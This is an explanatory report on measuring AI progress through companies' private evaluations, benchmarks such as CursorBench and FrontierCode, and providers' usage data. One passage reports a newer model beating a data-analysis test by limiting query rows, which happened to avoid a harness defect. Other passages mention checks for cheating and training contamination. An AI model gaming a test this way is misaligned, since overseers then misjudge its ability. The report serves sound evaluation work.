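# Using companies' private test results and usage data to measure AI progress

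## What companies learn about AI models that the public does not

Most public knowledge of how fast artificial intelligence is improving comes from published tests that researchers run on new models. Companies also have their own evidence. A business that sells software built on an AI model will usually try a new model on its own work before adopting it, then track how it performs with paying customers. Few of these businesses publish what they find, so much of what people know about AI models in ordinary use never reaches the researchers, forecasters and regulators who want it.

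A *model provider* is a company that trains a model and sells access to it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A *deployer* is a company that builds a product or an internal process on a model, usually another company's. The *end user* is the person who types the question. A company can be both a provider and a deployer. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models to other firms and also runs its own coding product, Claude Code.

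The *harness* is the software that turns a bare model into a product. It includes the written instructions (prompts) sent with each request, the tools the model may call, its memory of earlier exchanges and the checks on its output. The harness can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can reproduce published research. The score rose to 95% after staff fixed faulty grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

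### A support company changes its model

Take an invented company, Larkfield, which answers customers' messages for online shops. Its chatbot runs on a provider's model, the provider has just released a successor, and Larkfield must decide whether to switch. (The figures that follow are invented too.)

The engineers start with an *offline test*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they run before the model reaches users. Larkfield has 300 tasks from old conversations, including late parcels, double charges and refund requests that the shop's policy forbids. Each attempt is marked by either a few lines of code that check a database or a second AI model that compares the reply with written criteria. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome. If a travel chatbot writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation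 exists.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the engineers run every task repeatedly. Passing every run is a much harder standard than passing on average. A model that succeeds in 75% of attempts will get three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). At Larkfield, the old model passes 81% of attempts and the new one passes 86%.

That is promising, so the company moves to an *online test*, which compares models by what live users do after interacting with them. The usual form is the A/B test, in which software randomly assigns each incoming conversation to one of two models. For two weeks, Larkfield counts the conversations that close without a human employee stepping in. The old model resolves 58 in every 100 and the new one 60. The company then waits a week and counts the customers who come back with the same complaint. It finds that 6%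 of the old model's resolved conversations reopen, compared with 10% of the new model's. Excluding those, the old model has settled about 54.5 conversations in every 100 and the new one 54, so the new model no longer shows a gain.

Staff read the reopened conversations and find that in most of them, the new model had promised a refund after the payment system returned an error. None of the 300 offline tasks involved a broken payment system, so the offline test could not have caught the fault. Rather than stay with the old model, Larkfield rewrites the prompt, adds the failed conversations to its offline set and repeats both tests. It switches to the new model a month later.

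All of this is *private evaluation*, in which a company tests a model on its own tasks and publishes some or none of the results. Larkfield's first A/B test measured a *version change*, the difference in results when one model version replaces another and everything else stays the same. Its second test did not measure a version change because the prompt changed too.

Intercom, which sells a support chatbot named Fin, tests new OpenAI models on transcripts of real support conversations, then compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction in live A/B tests, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025). It had test results on GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of the model's release and switched from GPT-4 within days. Earlier, by October 2024, it had used Claude to power a new version of Fin. An Intercom executive told Fortune (2024) that the company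 looked at millions of answers and picked the model with the highest resolution rate, and that no single failure by the rival model had decided the choice. Intercom also lets customers run A/B tests of their own changes to Fin, scored on resolution, satisfaction and escalation (how often a human has to take over), and undo a change if something looks wrong, according to its *Announcing Evals and Releases*.

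These accounts are promotional, so they are better evidence of the procedure than of the size of any gain. They also deliberately leave out details. Intercom's launch post *Fin 2* lists answer accuracy, resolution rate and satisfaction among the company's criteria, then adds "many more things that our AI team won't let me share".

### Who can see what

Larkfield's provider would have struggled to find the refund fault. To the provider, a bad conversation looks like a good one, with a question, a courteous answer and a thank-you. The reopened ticket appears a week later, in Larkfield's own records. But the provider does have *usage data* from many customers, meaning records of what people ask a model to do and how the exchange goes.

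| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Traffic from many customers; its own tests | What happened after the model answered |
| Deployer | Outcomes, such as a reopened ticket or code that a programmer later reverted | Anything beyond its own product |
| End user | Their own exchanges, and whether the problem went away | How other users fared |
| Public | Benchmark scores, and whatever companies choose to publish | Most traffic and most outcomes |

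In practice, the division between what providers and deployers see is less clear. A provider with its own coding product sees outcomes there, as any deployer would. Some of the people a model affects are also not recorded as users in anyone's logs. For example, a job applicant may know that their application failed but never learn that the recruiter used a model to screen their CV. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists such people separately in its map of who holds what information.

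*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists interaction logs, incident reports and internal test metrics among the things that only the AI companies hold. Outside researchers rely on incomplete databases of AI incidents and on chat records that are old or heavily aggregated. Even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing the people in them, covered only users of the company's own app at the time. It left out business customers who reach the model through the API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's, so it would have missed a company like Larkfield.

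Companies do publish some of their private evidence. The coding-tool company Cursor publishes scores from its in-house test, CursorBench, and Anthropic publishes analyses of its usage data. But companies can engage in *selective disclosure*, publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Larkfield, for example, could truthfully advertise a 60% resolution rate and leave out the reopened tickets. One possible remedy, alongside broader proposals for monitoring models after release, is *pooled reporting*, in which several companies give their results to one trusted body that publishes only combined figures.

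### How the public measures progress

The basic instrument is the benchmark, an offline test that everybody uses, with a shared set of tasks and a scoring rule. Benchmarks let outsiders compare models on the same questions, but they become less useful as models improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers wrote to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Once models score near the top, a test can no longer tell them apart. Stanford HAI also cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid, and warns of contamination, where a model has met the test questions during training. Even when a score is sound, average accuracy gives little information about where a model fails or how its abilities carry over beyond the test, as *AI Measurement Science* points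 out.

A *capability index* tries to get round the wearing-out problem by combining models' scores on many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its index from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability *C* and each benchmark an unknown difficulty *D*. In the standard form of the theory, the expected score is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks on the scale, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, uses the scale to make simple forecasts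 and look for sudden accelerations. The index cannot measure skills that none of its benchmarks test, and handling a refund when the payment system is down may well be one of them.

A task time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It does not measure how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that the tasks are much cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the human times are for people with little background on the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the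 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for models than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), extended the method with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to progress on the time-horizon measure but did worse on work that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

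Forecasts mostly extend these curves, so they share the curves' uncertainty. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her software forecasts much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was wide enough to allow very different views of the model's abilities.

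*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the opposite complaint. It compares time horizons inferred from public index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap is to be expected given METR's caution about clean tasks, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam also discusses. Still, a gap that large is hard to dismiss, and nobody could have seen it before the companies released their figures.

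Providers have begun to publish more about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Models learn to write code and act as assistants in a later stage, so pretraining loss does not directly measure anything a customer would notice. None of these figures covers what happens inside a company like Larkfield.

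### What safety assessment asks

Safety assessors examine what serious harm a model could do, whether it would tend to do it, and whether safeguards and human oversight would stop it in time. They are less concerned with typical performance, since a model that handles 99 requests in 100 perfectly may still be unacceptable because of the other one. Assessors do much of this work before release, but Stein and Dunlop explain that this cannot be enough, because a system may behave differently in a new setting or when connected to other tools, and nobody foresees all of its uses.

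Assessors also rely on evidence that they cannot always publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers must take most of the reasoning on trust.

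### What private evidence might add

Private evidence could show where models fail in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures on OpenAI's own research staff from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In these figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models, a spread that a single average would have hidden. OpenAI's researchers are hardly typical users, however, and comparable figures from support desks, law firms or hospitals would be more informative about the wider economy.

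Companies' private test results could also show how quality changes from version to version. A deployer can run the same tasks through the same harness on each new model, often within days of release, whereas METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and skips some models. But private tests become outdated, as public ones do. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed one attempt at short problems and missed the model's gains on longer ones.

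An apparent improvement can also mislead. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. He read the transcripts before passing the result on and found that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. An outsider who saw only the nine-point gain could not have known this.

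## Test results that application companies publish themselves

Application companies that publish their own test results mostly do so through one-off reports on how new models performed, benchmarks they maintain with a public table of scores, or a few words of praise in a provider's launch announcement. All of these reflect both the model's quality and that of the company's harness without separating them, and nearly all come from companies with a product to sell.

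### Two security companies, two opposite reports

ZeroPath sells software that scans code for security flaws. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, co-founder Dean Valentine (2025) argued that the company had gained almost nothing from months of rising benchmark scores.

ZeroPath started in June 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When it moved parts of its service to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new model did so well that scores on the company's recently built internal benchmark began to approach the maximum. ZeroPath then tried nearly every major release billed as an improvement. An October 2024 update, which users called Claude 3.6, brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other model made a significant difference to the benchmark or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. That included OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.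 ZeroPath's scanner improved a lot over this period, but through ordinary engineering.

Valentine hesitated to publish this because ZeroPath's own design might have been at fault. He went ahead after talking to other founders of AI start-ups backed by Y Combinator. Most said that a provider would announce a model with good benchmark scores, and the model would then do a mediocre job on their own tests. The founders worked in different industries, so a flaw in one company's harness could not easily explain their shared experience.

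Valentine considered three causes. First, AI companies might be training models on the answers, since almost every benchmark they cited at launch had a public test set. Second, the benchmarks might measure the wrong thing. Most consisted of short, self-contained puzzles, while ZeroPath needed a model to navigate a codebase too large to read at once, work out what the application was supposed to protect and find where the protection failed. Third, the models might have the ability but also a habit of overreporting problems. Even when ZeroPath told them to report only flaws that affected a live service, they kept flagging harmless code as a "potential" problem. Valentine suspected that training had led them to try to sound clever in conversation. Someone chatting with a model can ignore this habit, but it does damage in software that chains many model calls together.

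These explanations have different consequences for using benchmarks to track AI progress. If the companies cheat, the scores mean little. If the tests are too narrow, the scores are valid but are weak evidence of how well models do other work. If a habit keeps models from using abilities they already have, a small change in training or prompting could make those abilities appear suddenly.

Valentine also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, and readers there proposed further explanations. Someone who had worked on evaluation at OpenAI thought the gains were real but narrow, with large improvements in mathematics and tightly specified coding and weaker evidence of improvement on vaguer tasks. A Google DeepMind employee said that the company tried hard to keep test answers out of its training data, but conceded that it tuned its models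 towards well-known benchmarks and probably overfitted somewhat. Another reader cited a private quiz run by the search company Kagi, on which GPT-4.5 scored 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Kagi keeps its questions offline, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gap.

Other readers suspected that the results reflected how ZeroPath used the new models. One, who worked on the same kind of product and had seen the same pattern, could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or his team had failed to elicit it. The models seemed to need different prompts, and his team had not yet put serious work into writing them. Another asked whether ZeroPath was putting each new model into a harness tuned for an old one, which is reasonable business practice but inflates the old model's baseline. The same reader wondered whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already nearly saturated the benchmark,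 leaving later models little room to beat it. Valentine's description makes this plausible, but he published no scores that would settle the question.

The work may also have been too long for the models. Tracing a flaw through a large codebase would probably take a professional much more than an hour, and judging by METR's time horizons, models of early 2025 would do badly on tasks of that length. If so, models could improve steadily for months without ZeroPath noticing, and then seem to improve all at once.

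Valentine later softened the post, crediting Claude 3.7 with its small gain and admitting that his original wording had exaggerated the difficulties. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a reader asked whether his experience had changed. Valentine apparently replied "Completely different" and called the vulnerabilities that ZeroPath was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models "crazy". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly thought that an incremental improvement in that November's models had crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder coding problems. Valentine's apparent reversal fits the long-task explanation, but better prompts and a better harness could also have produced it, and the reply included no figures.

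ZeroPath's next report, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), was much easier to check because Walker published the code and data. The report tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 functions with known security flaws, taken from real open-source software. Depending on the prompt, the model found between 25.1% and 28.5% of the flaws. It also reported problems in more than a third of the functions after their owners had fixed them, and many of those were probably false alarms.

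Walker's results also show how much the prompt can matter. One of his measures counts a success only when the model flags the flawed version of a function and clears the repaired one. GPT-4 scored 12.9% on this measure in a 2024 study. Opus 4.6 scored 13.6% when Walker asked only for a list of flaws, and 23.2% when he required a detailed justification and had a second AI agent review it. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no, but a company that tried only the simplest prompt might have reported that models had barely improved in two years. The set-up with the reviewing agent was also the least consistent. It found 160 of the flaws in at least one of three runs but only 83 in all three, even though its overall score hardly changed between runs. A published average would not show this inconsistency, though a customer who scanned the same code twice would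 notice it.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weak points), had very different results in August 2025. Its pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% with GPT-5, according to de Moor and Ziegler (2025) in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. The "doubling" in the title comes from a separate trial on live targets, in which the agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same limited time. The median number of steps it needed to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17, and its false alarm rate on one type of flaw fell from 18% to zero.

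In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5 had performed about as well as its predecessor o3 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weakened system. De Moor and Ziegler do not dispute that finding. They attribute the difference to their platform, which gives the model security tools designed for AI, divides the work among specialised agents and uses a central coordinator to direct them.

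For the live trial, XBOW says that it ran the same agent as the week before and changed only the model. If the benchmark comparison was equally clean, the 24 points measure how much GPT-5 improved results inside XBOW's harness. OpenAI's flat result suggests that the gain in another harness could be close to zero. The old baseline was also a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, so the comparison does not measure a change from one version of a model to the next. De Moor and Ziegler do not give the number of benchmark tasks or any margin of error. They do acknowledge that XBOW's automatic checker wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's attacks of one type, and errors like these overstate a new model's improvement.

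The two companies' reports conflict less than they seem to. De Moor and Ziegler recall that early reasoning models made XBOW's agent worse. One of them, DeepSeek R1, spent many minutes reasoning and concluded that a website had a flaw before sending it a single request, then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. XBOW gained little from o3 either. In March 2025 it might well have agreed with Valentine about reasoning models, but five months later it reported its largest gain yet. Both reports are probably honest accounts of what the companies saw, but each covers one harness at one moment. XBOW also had a commercial reason to publish, since its post credits the company's own platform with unlocking the model. Valentine published even though he feared that his post would reflect badly on his team.

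### CursorBench

A standing benchmark avoids some of these problems, because a company that publishes every model's score has less freedom to choose which results people see. The best-known example from an application company is CursorBench. Cursor sells a coding tool that runs on models from all the main providers. It built CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains the benchmark.

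*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes how Cursor draws its benchmark tasks from real work. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives Cursor both a developer's original request and the code the developer eventually accepted. The requests are often vague. One task consists of an error report and the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the task tests whether the model challenges or follows the mistake. The worst failures are probably rare in the benchmark, because if the agent makes such a mess that the developer gives up, there may be no finished code to trace.

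Cursor tests each model at several effort levels, which set how long it may think. It publishes a correctness score along with the average cost, number of steps and amount of text processed. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* explains that Cursor also runs online tests to catch cases where developers' satisfaction doesn't match the automatic score. The public table includes only the offline scores.

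These are some of the scores that Cursor listed for version 4.1 at the start of December 2026:

| Model and effort level | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 53.4% | $4.26 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
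| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 42.7% | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The effort level can matter as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 gains more than 15 points between its lowest and highest settings, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, scores higher with maximum effort than Opus 5.5 does with little. The table contains no GPT-6 model, although Anthropic was already comparing its own models with GPT-6 Astra in November. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful but gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether the four-point gap between Neon and Fable 5.2 is real.

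### Why the versions do not form a trend

Cursor replaces and adds tasks in its test as models improve. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about how a codebase works, and improved the grading of some older tasks. Version 3.2 added harder tool use and tests of whether a model follows instructions. Version 4.0 added much longer problems, and version 4.1 changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

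This keeps the test useful to Cursor, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The scores below come from the tables that Cursor (2026) published for version 3.1 and from its later pages for versions 3.2 and 4.0 and the current version. A dash means the model does not appear.

| Model and effort level | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | 70.5% | – | – |
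| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, max | – | 70.0% | 46.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | – | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | – | – | 57.8% | 58.1% |

The test got harder. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 25.5 points lower on version 4.0 than on version 3.2. Someone who plotted only the best score from each version might wrongly conclude that coding models had got worse, because the plot would start at 72.9% in June 2026 and end at 65.4% in December.

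Adding those points back would not make scores comparable across versions, because different models lost different amounts. Opus 5 dropped 23.4 points and Composer 2.5 dropped 28.4. Even the small revision from 4.0 to 4.1 moved scores in opposite directions. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort gained 3.6 points, while Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort lost 4.9. Part of this may be noise, and the longer time limit may have helped some models more than others. To measure a trend, an analyst would have to treat each version as a separate benchmark and link them through the models tested on both, as a capability index does. Those links would be weak because only a few models appear in more than two versions.

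Scores on the same version of the benchmark can be hard to compare too. On version 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 60.0%. But LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) cites a note in Anthropic's system card, the test report that accompanies a model, that Cursor attributes part of Fable 5.2's score to improvements in prompts and harness. The 8.2-point difference therefore doesn't come from the model alone, and Cursor has not said how much of it does.

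Epoch AI republishes results from Cursor's leaderboard, listing each effort level as a separate entry. Outsiders can analyse these scores but cannot rerun the tasks.

### How much of the score belongs to Cursor

A test by Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, gives some idea of how much a harness affects a model's results. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, ran Fable 5 on the same 200 coding tasks, first in Anthropic's Claude Code and then in Cursor. Each task involved code that had once contained a security flaw, but the agent was not told this. In Claude Code, Fable 5 wrote working code for 59.8% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 19%. In Cursor, the figures were 72.6% and 29%.

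One of the tasks shows how this can happen. The model had to write a file store that would block any request for access outside its own folder. In Claude Code, its first draft included every necessary check, but the harness rejected the draft because the model had not read the file it was replacing. When the model rewrote the file, it left out one of the checks. The version it wrote in Cursor included that check. The model could write the secure version in both cases, and the rule about reading a file before replacing it led to the flaw.

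Cursor's harness is not better for every model, though. A month later, *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) found that Sonnet 5 did better in Claude Code, partly because it kept running out of time in Cursor. An analyst therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from every CursorBench score. These comparisons are also limited because Endor Labs ran each task only once. In addition, during the Fable 5 test, Cursor was switching between versions of the model with and without extended reasoning, probably because it was still tuning the integration.

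Cursor tests all models in its own product, so CursorBench is a fair guide to which model works best in Cursor. It is weaker evidence about which model is best in general, because a model that happens to suit Cursor's tools will score higher.

### A judge with its own models

Cursor sells a family of models called Composer, which compete with the models it ranks. This weakens Anthropic's claim that Cursor is "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on independent coding benchmarks, but beat them on CursorBench when all the models ran at their default settings. At their highest settings, both rivals scored slightly above Composer on CursorBench 3.1, with 64.8% and 64.3% against its 63.2%.

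Cursor trained Composer for its own agent, and the test tasks come from sessions in the same product, so one would expect the model to do well there even without any bias in the scoring. Composer also cost 55 cents a task, against more than $11 for Opus 4.7 at full effort, and many customers would care more about that difference than about a point or two of accuracy.

Cursor's later conduct is mixed evidence. When it introduced the longer tasks of version 4.0, its own model, Composer 2.5, fell to 27.7% and 73rd place out of 81 entries. Cursor published the result, which a company trying to flatter its own product would be unlikely to do. The table for version 4.1 then left out Composer, along with the DeepSeek and GLM models that had appeared before. Cursor may simply not have rerun them all, but customers can no longer see how its own model compares.

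Cursor also has close ties to one of the providers. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026, later signed a $60 billion deal to buy Cursor, and The Stack reports that the two companies had already trained a model together. On version 3.2 of the benchmark, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at about $1.50 a task, far less than most rivals with similar scores cost. Cursor marked the score with an asterisk and explained that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor could not say how much this had raised the score, and said it had removed the data for future models.

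Cursor deserves some credit for the disclosure, but the episode shows that private benchmarks can be contaminated even when companies keep the test tasks secret. CursorBench draws on Cursor's real work, and the code behind that work had reached a model provider by another route. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this if Cursor had not disclosed it. There is no obvious sign that the table favours Grok now, as Grok 4.7 sits well below the leading models from Google and Anthropic.

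### Cognition's FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed its benchmark for publication from the start. The benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is meant to test whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's code, since code can pass every automatic test and still be something no maintainer wants. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

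The maintainers set the grading criteria. Some are blockers, which a solution must meet to score anything. Others, such as readable style, only affect how high it scores. If a model writes tests for its own repair, the graders run those tests on the original broken code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the fault.

One task asks the model to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a longer warning and the old method for the rest. The program behaves correctly because both methods currently print to the same place. But if somebody later changes where warnings go, the two parts of each longer warning will end up in different places. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the code, but it would have passed most older benchmarks.

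On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 came first with 13.4%. Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, reached 29.3%, according to figures from its system card reproduced in Digital Applied (2026). The number of solutions that cleared every blocker therefore rose from about seven in 50 to about 15. The gain is large, but on a test this small, a handful of tasks can change the score substantially.

FrontierCode already has the same versioning problem as CursorBench. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These scores cannot extend the earlier series because the test had changed. The models also ran at different effort levels, with Gemini 4 Carbon at medium.

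Cognition has a less direct interest in the results than Cursor does, since the table does not rank Devin, but it gains attention whenever a provider cites its benchmark. Its post describes one promotional claim inconsistently. The opening says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than a rival benchmark. Further down, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, which would include correct solutions that fail, and the comparison is with several benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report each model's score at the effort level where it did best, and they do not describe the harness in which the models ran. Readers therefore cannot separate the model's contribution from the harness's, and they cannot run the test in another harness because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition does offer to evaluate any model maker's models,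 so providers can at least check their own scores.

### Praise in launch announcements

The public is most likely to see evidence from companies that deploy AI models when a provider launches a model and quotes its customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it cited results from the payments company Stripe, the trading firm IMC, and Hebbia, which sells AI tools for financial analysis. Anthropic later published its interview with Cursor's Schmidt.

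| Customer | Reported result for Fable 5 | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Completed in one day a migration across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months | How anyone arrived at the two months, which harness the model used, how long people spent checking the work, what went wrong |
| Hebbia | Highest score of any model on its finance benchmark | The score, the rivals' scores, the number of questions, the harness, the kinds of error |
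| IMC | "Aced" its trading-analysis tests "nearly across the board" | Any score, the number of tests, how earlier models did, where the model fell short |
| Cursor | 72.9% on CursorBench, a new high | The number of tasks, the margin of error, the rivals' scores, what happened in the other 27% |

Stripe's result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. It covers one job, and the two months are an estimate of how long people would have needed, since no one also did the migration by hand. The result suggests that Fable 5 could carry out a very large and repetitive change under the right conditions. But Stripe may have built special tools for the job, and its engineers may have spent weeks preparing or reviewing it. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the previous model, Opus 4.8, had tried the same migration. If Opus 4.8 could have done it in two days, the result would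 still be strong evidence of what AI can do in general, but it would be of little use for judging Fable 5.

IMC's praise has a different weakness. If a model gets nearly everything right, the test is close to saturated. Valentine's benchmark may also have been close to saturated in 2025, when he drew the opposite conclusion from it, that progress had stalled.

Cursor's figure is the easiest to put in context because the rest of the table is public. On version 3.1, the best model from another provider, GPT-5.5, had scored 64.3%, so Fable 5's lead was large. Fable 5 was also expensive, at $18 a task against GPT-5.5's $4.37. Schmidt's team was suspicious of the result, so they read through the model's work on the hardest tasks to check for cheating and concluded that it had solved the problems properly. Few published testimonials are backed by such a check. The interview's other evidence is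 much weaker. Schmidt asked Fable 5 to land a rocket on the moon in a space-flight simulator, and it succeeded in a couple of hours, whereas Claude Opus had failed after more than 12. Each model made only one attempt, and Schmidt had chosen the task because it was a personal favourite.

Harness effects are almost impossible to judge from any of these quotations. Cursor at least runs all models through the same product. Hebbia and IMC may do so too, but the announcement does not describe their set-ups. Fable 5's results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions, so the firm's published score blended two models. A drug company's questions might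 trigger the safeguards constantly, though a bank's financial questions would seldom do so.

The larger problem is that the model's developer chooses who gets quoted. Anthropic, which described its customers' comments as "a selection", had chosen which customers received the model early and then which of their remarks to print. A company in ZeroPath's position in March 2025, with nothing good to report, would not have been quoted. Customers also have reasons to be generous, since a favourable quotation brings them publicity and may help them keep early access to the next model. Even if each result is accurate, readers would learn only about the places where the model did well.

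Companies can publish more informative results just as quickly. Mercor builds tests of AI on professional work, and its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) came out the same day as Fable 5. It reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on a software-engineering benchmark, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, plus or minus 6.3. It also reports separate scores for building systems and diagnosing faults, and Fable 5 was the only model that scored higher on diagnosis than on building. Because Mercor gives the margins, readers can tell that the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and that the four older models, which scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, were too close to rank.

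## How model providers analyse and publish usage data

Model providers hold records of how people use their models, and since late 2024 several have published analyses of this data. These analyses cover far more people and kinds of work than any one company's private tests, but they are harder to interpret than test scores because users choose their own tasks. They give fairly good evidence of what people ask AI models to do, weaker evidence of whether the models do it well, and almost no evidence of whether a new model does it better than its predecessor.

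### How Anthropic Insights turns conversations into percentages

Anthropic studies user conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which was named Clio until August 2026. Staff could not simply read the conversations themselves, because there are millions of messages a day and people paste in medical details and company secrets. Instead, Claude reads them, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*).

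The analysts begin with a random sample. For the first general survey of usage, they drew one million conversations from about a week in October 2024. The results depend on whether they sample conversations or replies. If they pick whole conversations at random, each has the same chance of selection. If they instead pick individual replies from Claude and look up the conversation each came from, a conversation with 20 replies is roughly 20 times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one, so long coding sessions take up more of the results.

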